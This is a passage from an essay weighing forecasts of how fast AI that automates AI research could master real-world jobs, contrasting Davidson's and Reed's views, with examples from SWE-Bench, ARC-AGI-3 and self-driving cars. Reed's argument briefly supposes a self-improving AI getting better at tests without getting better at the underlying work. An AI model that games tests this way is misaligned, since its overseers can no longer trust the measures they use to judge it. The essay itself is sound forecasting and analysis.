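Davidson thinks a different kind of deal would usually solve this problem. An AI company could train a separate copy of its AI on each firm's data, for that firm's use only. Learning would be slower because nobody would pool the data, and some firms might still refuse because they didn't trust the AI company. But once one firm in a competitive industry had automated its work, its rivals would find it hard to keep refusing. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

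### Skills that need practice in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at nearly everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work those tests are supposed to represent.

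Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps of doing the work. Training a model on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. Programming is the main exception, because a program's text is the work itself. If a job has no relevant data, a model gains nothing from being able to learn a thousand times more from each example.

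Reed gives two reasons why simulation wouldn't supply the missing data. First, an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task that it can't attempt for real. He cites a finding about SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes an automatic grader accepts. Second, some information comes into existence only when people act. Nobody can look up how millions of customers will respond to a product that doesn't exist yet, so a simulator's answer would be a guess.

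Reed is right that no algorithm can recover facts that its data doesn't contain. But a new employee also starts out knowing nothing about the firm's customers, and usually becomes useful within months. Without the missing data, an AI couldn't be expert at every job on its first day. The time it needed to catch up would depend on how quickly it learned after starting.

Reed doubts that a data centre could produce a system that learns quickly on the job, because its researchers would lack a sufficiently varied set of real problems for comparing algorithms. This objection has weakened since he made it in May 2026. Models that could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games that spring had mastered them by September. Developers can evidently build and test fast learning in unfamiliar settings entirely on computers, at least when the settings are small and respond at once. AI can also do some superhuman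 work without being deployed across the economy. It solved open problems in mathematics this way, because a program could check the proofs.

Davidson and Reed both expect AI to need real-world data for most jobs, but they disagree about how long it would take to get. As Transformer reports, Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that AI would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Enough delays like these could add several years to the process. Davidson's four months cover only the recording, although his guess of a year for competitive industries leaves some time for failed attempts.

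The need for real-world experience could slow AI that improves AI, as it slowed self-driving cars. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which found that self-driving cars took decades to develop because safety and practical limits controlled how fast each version could gain experience. A more sample-efficient system would need fewer rounds of testing, but it couldn't make each round much shorter. If a round takes six months, cutting the number of rounds from 20 to three reduces the wait from ten years to 18 months.
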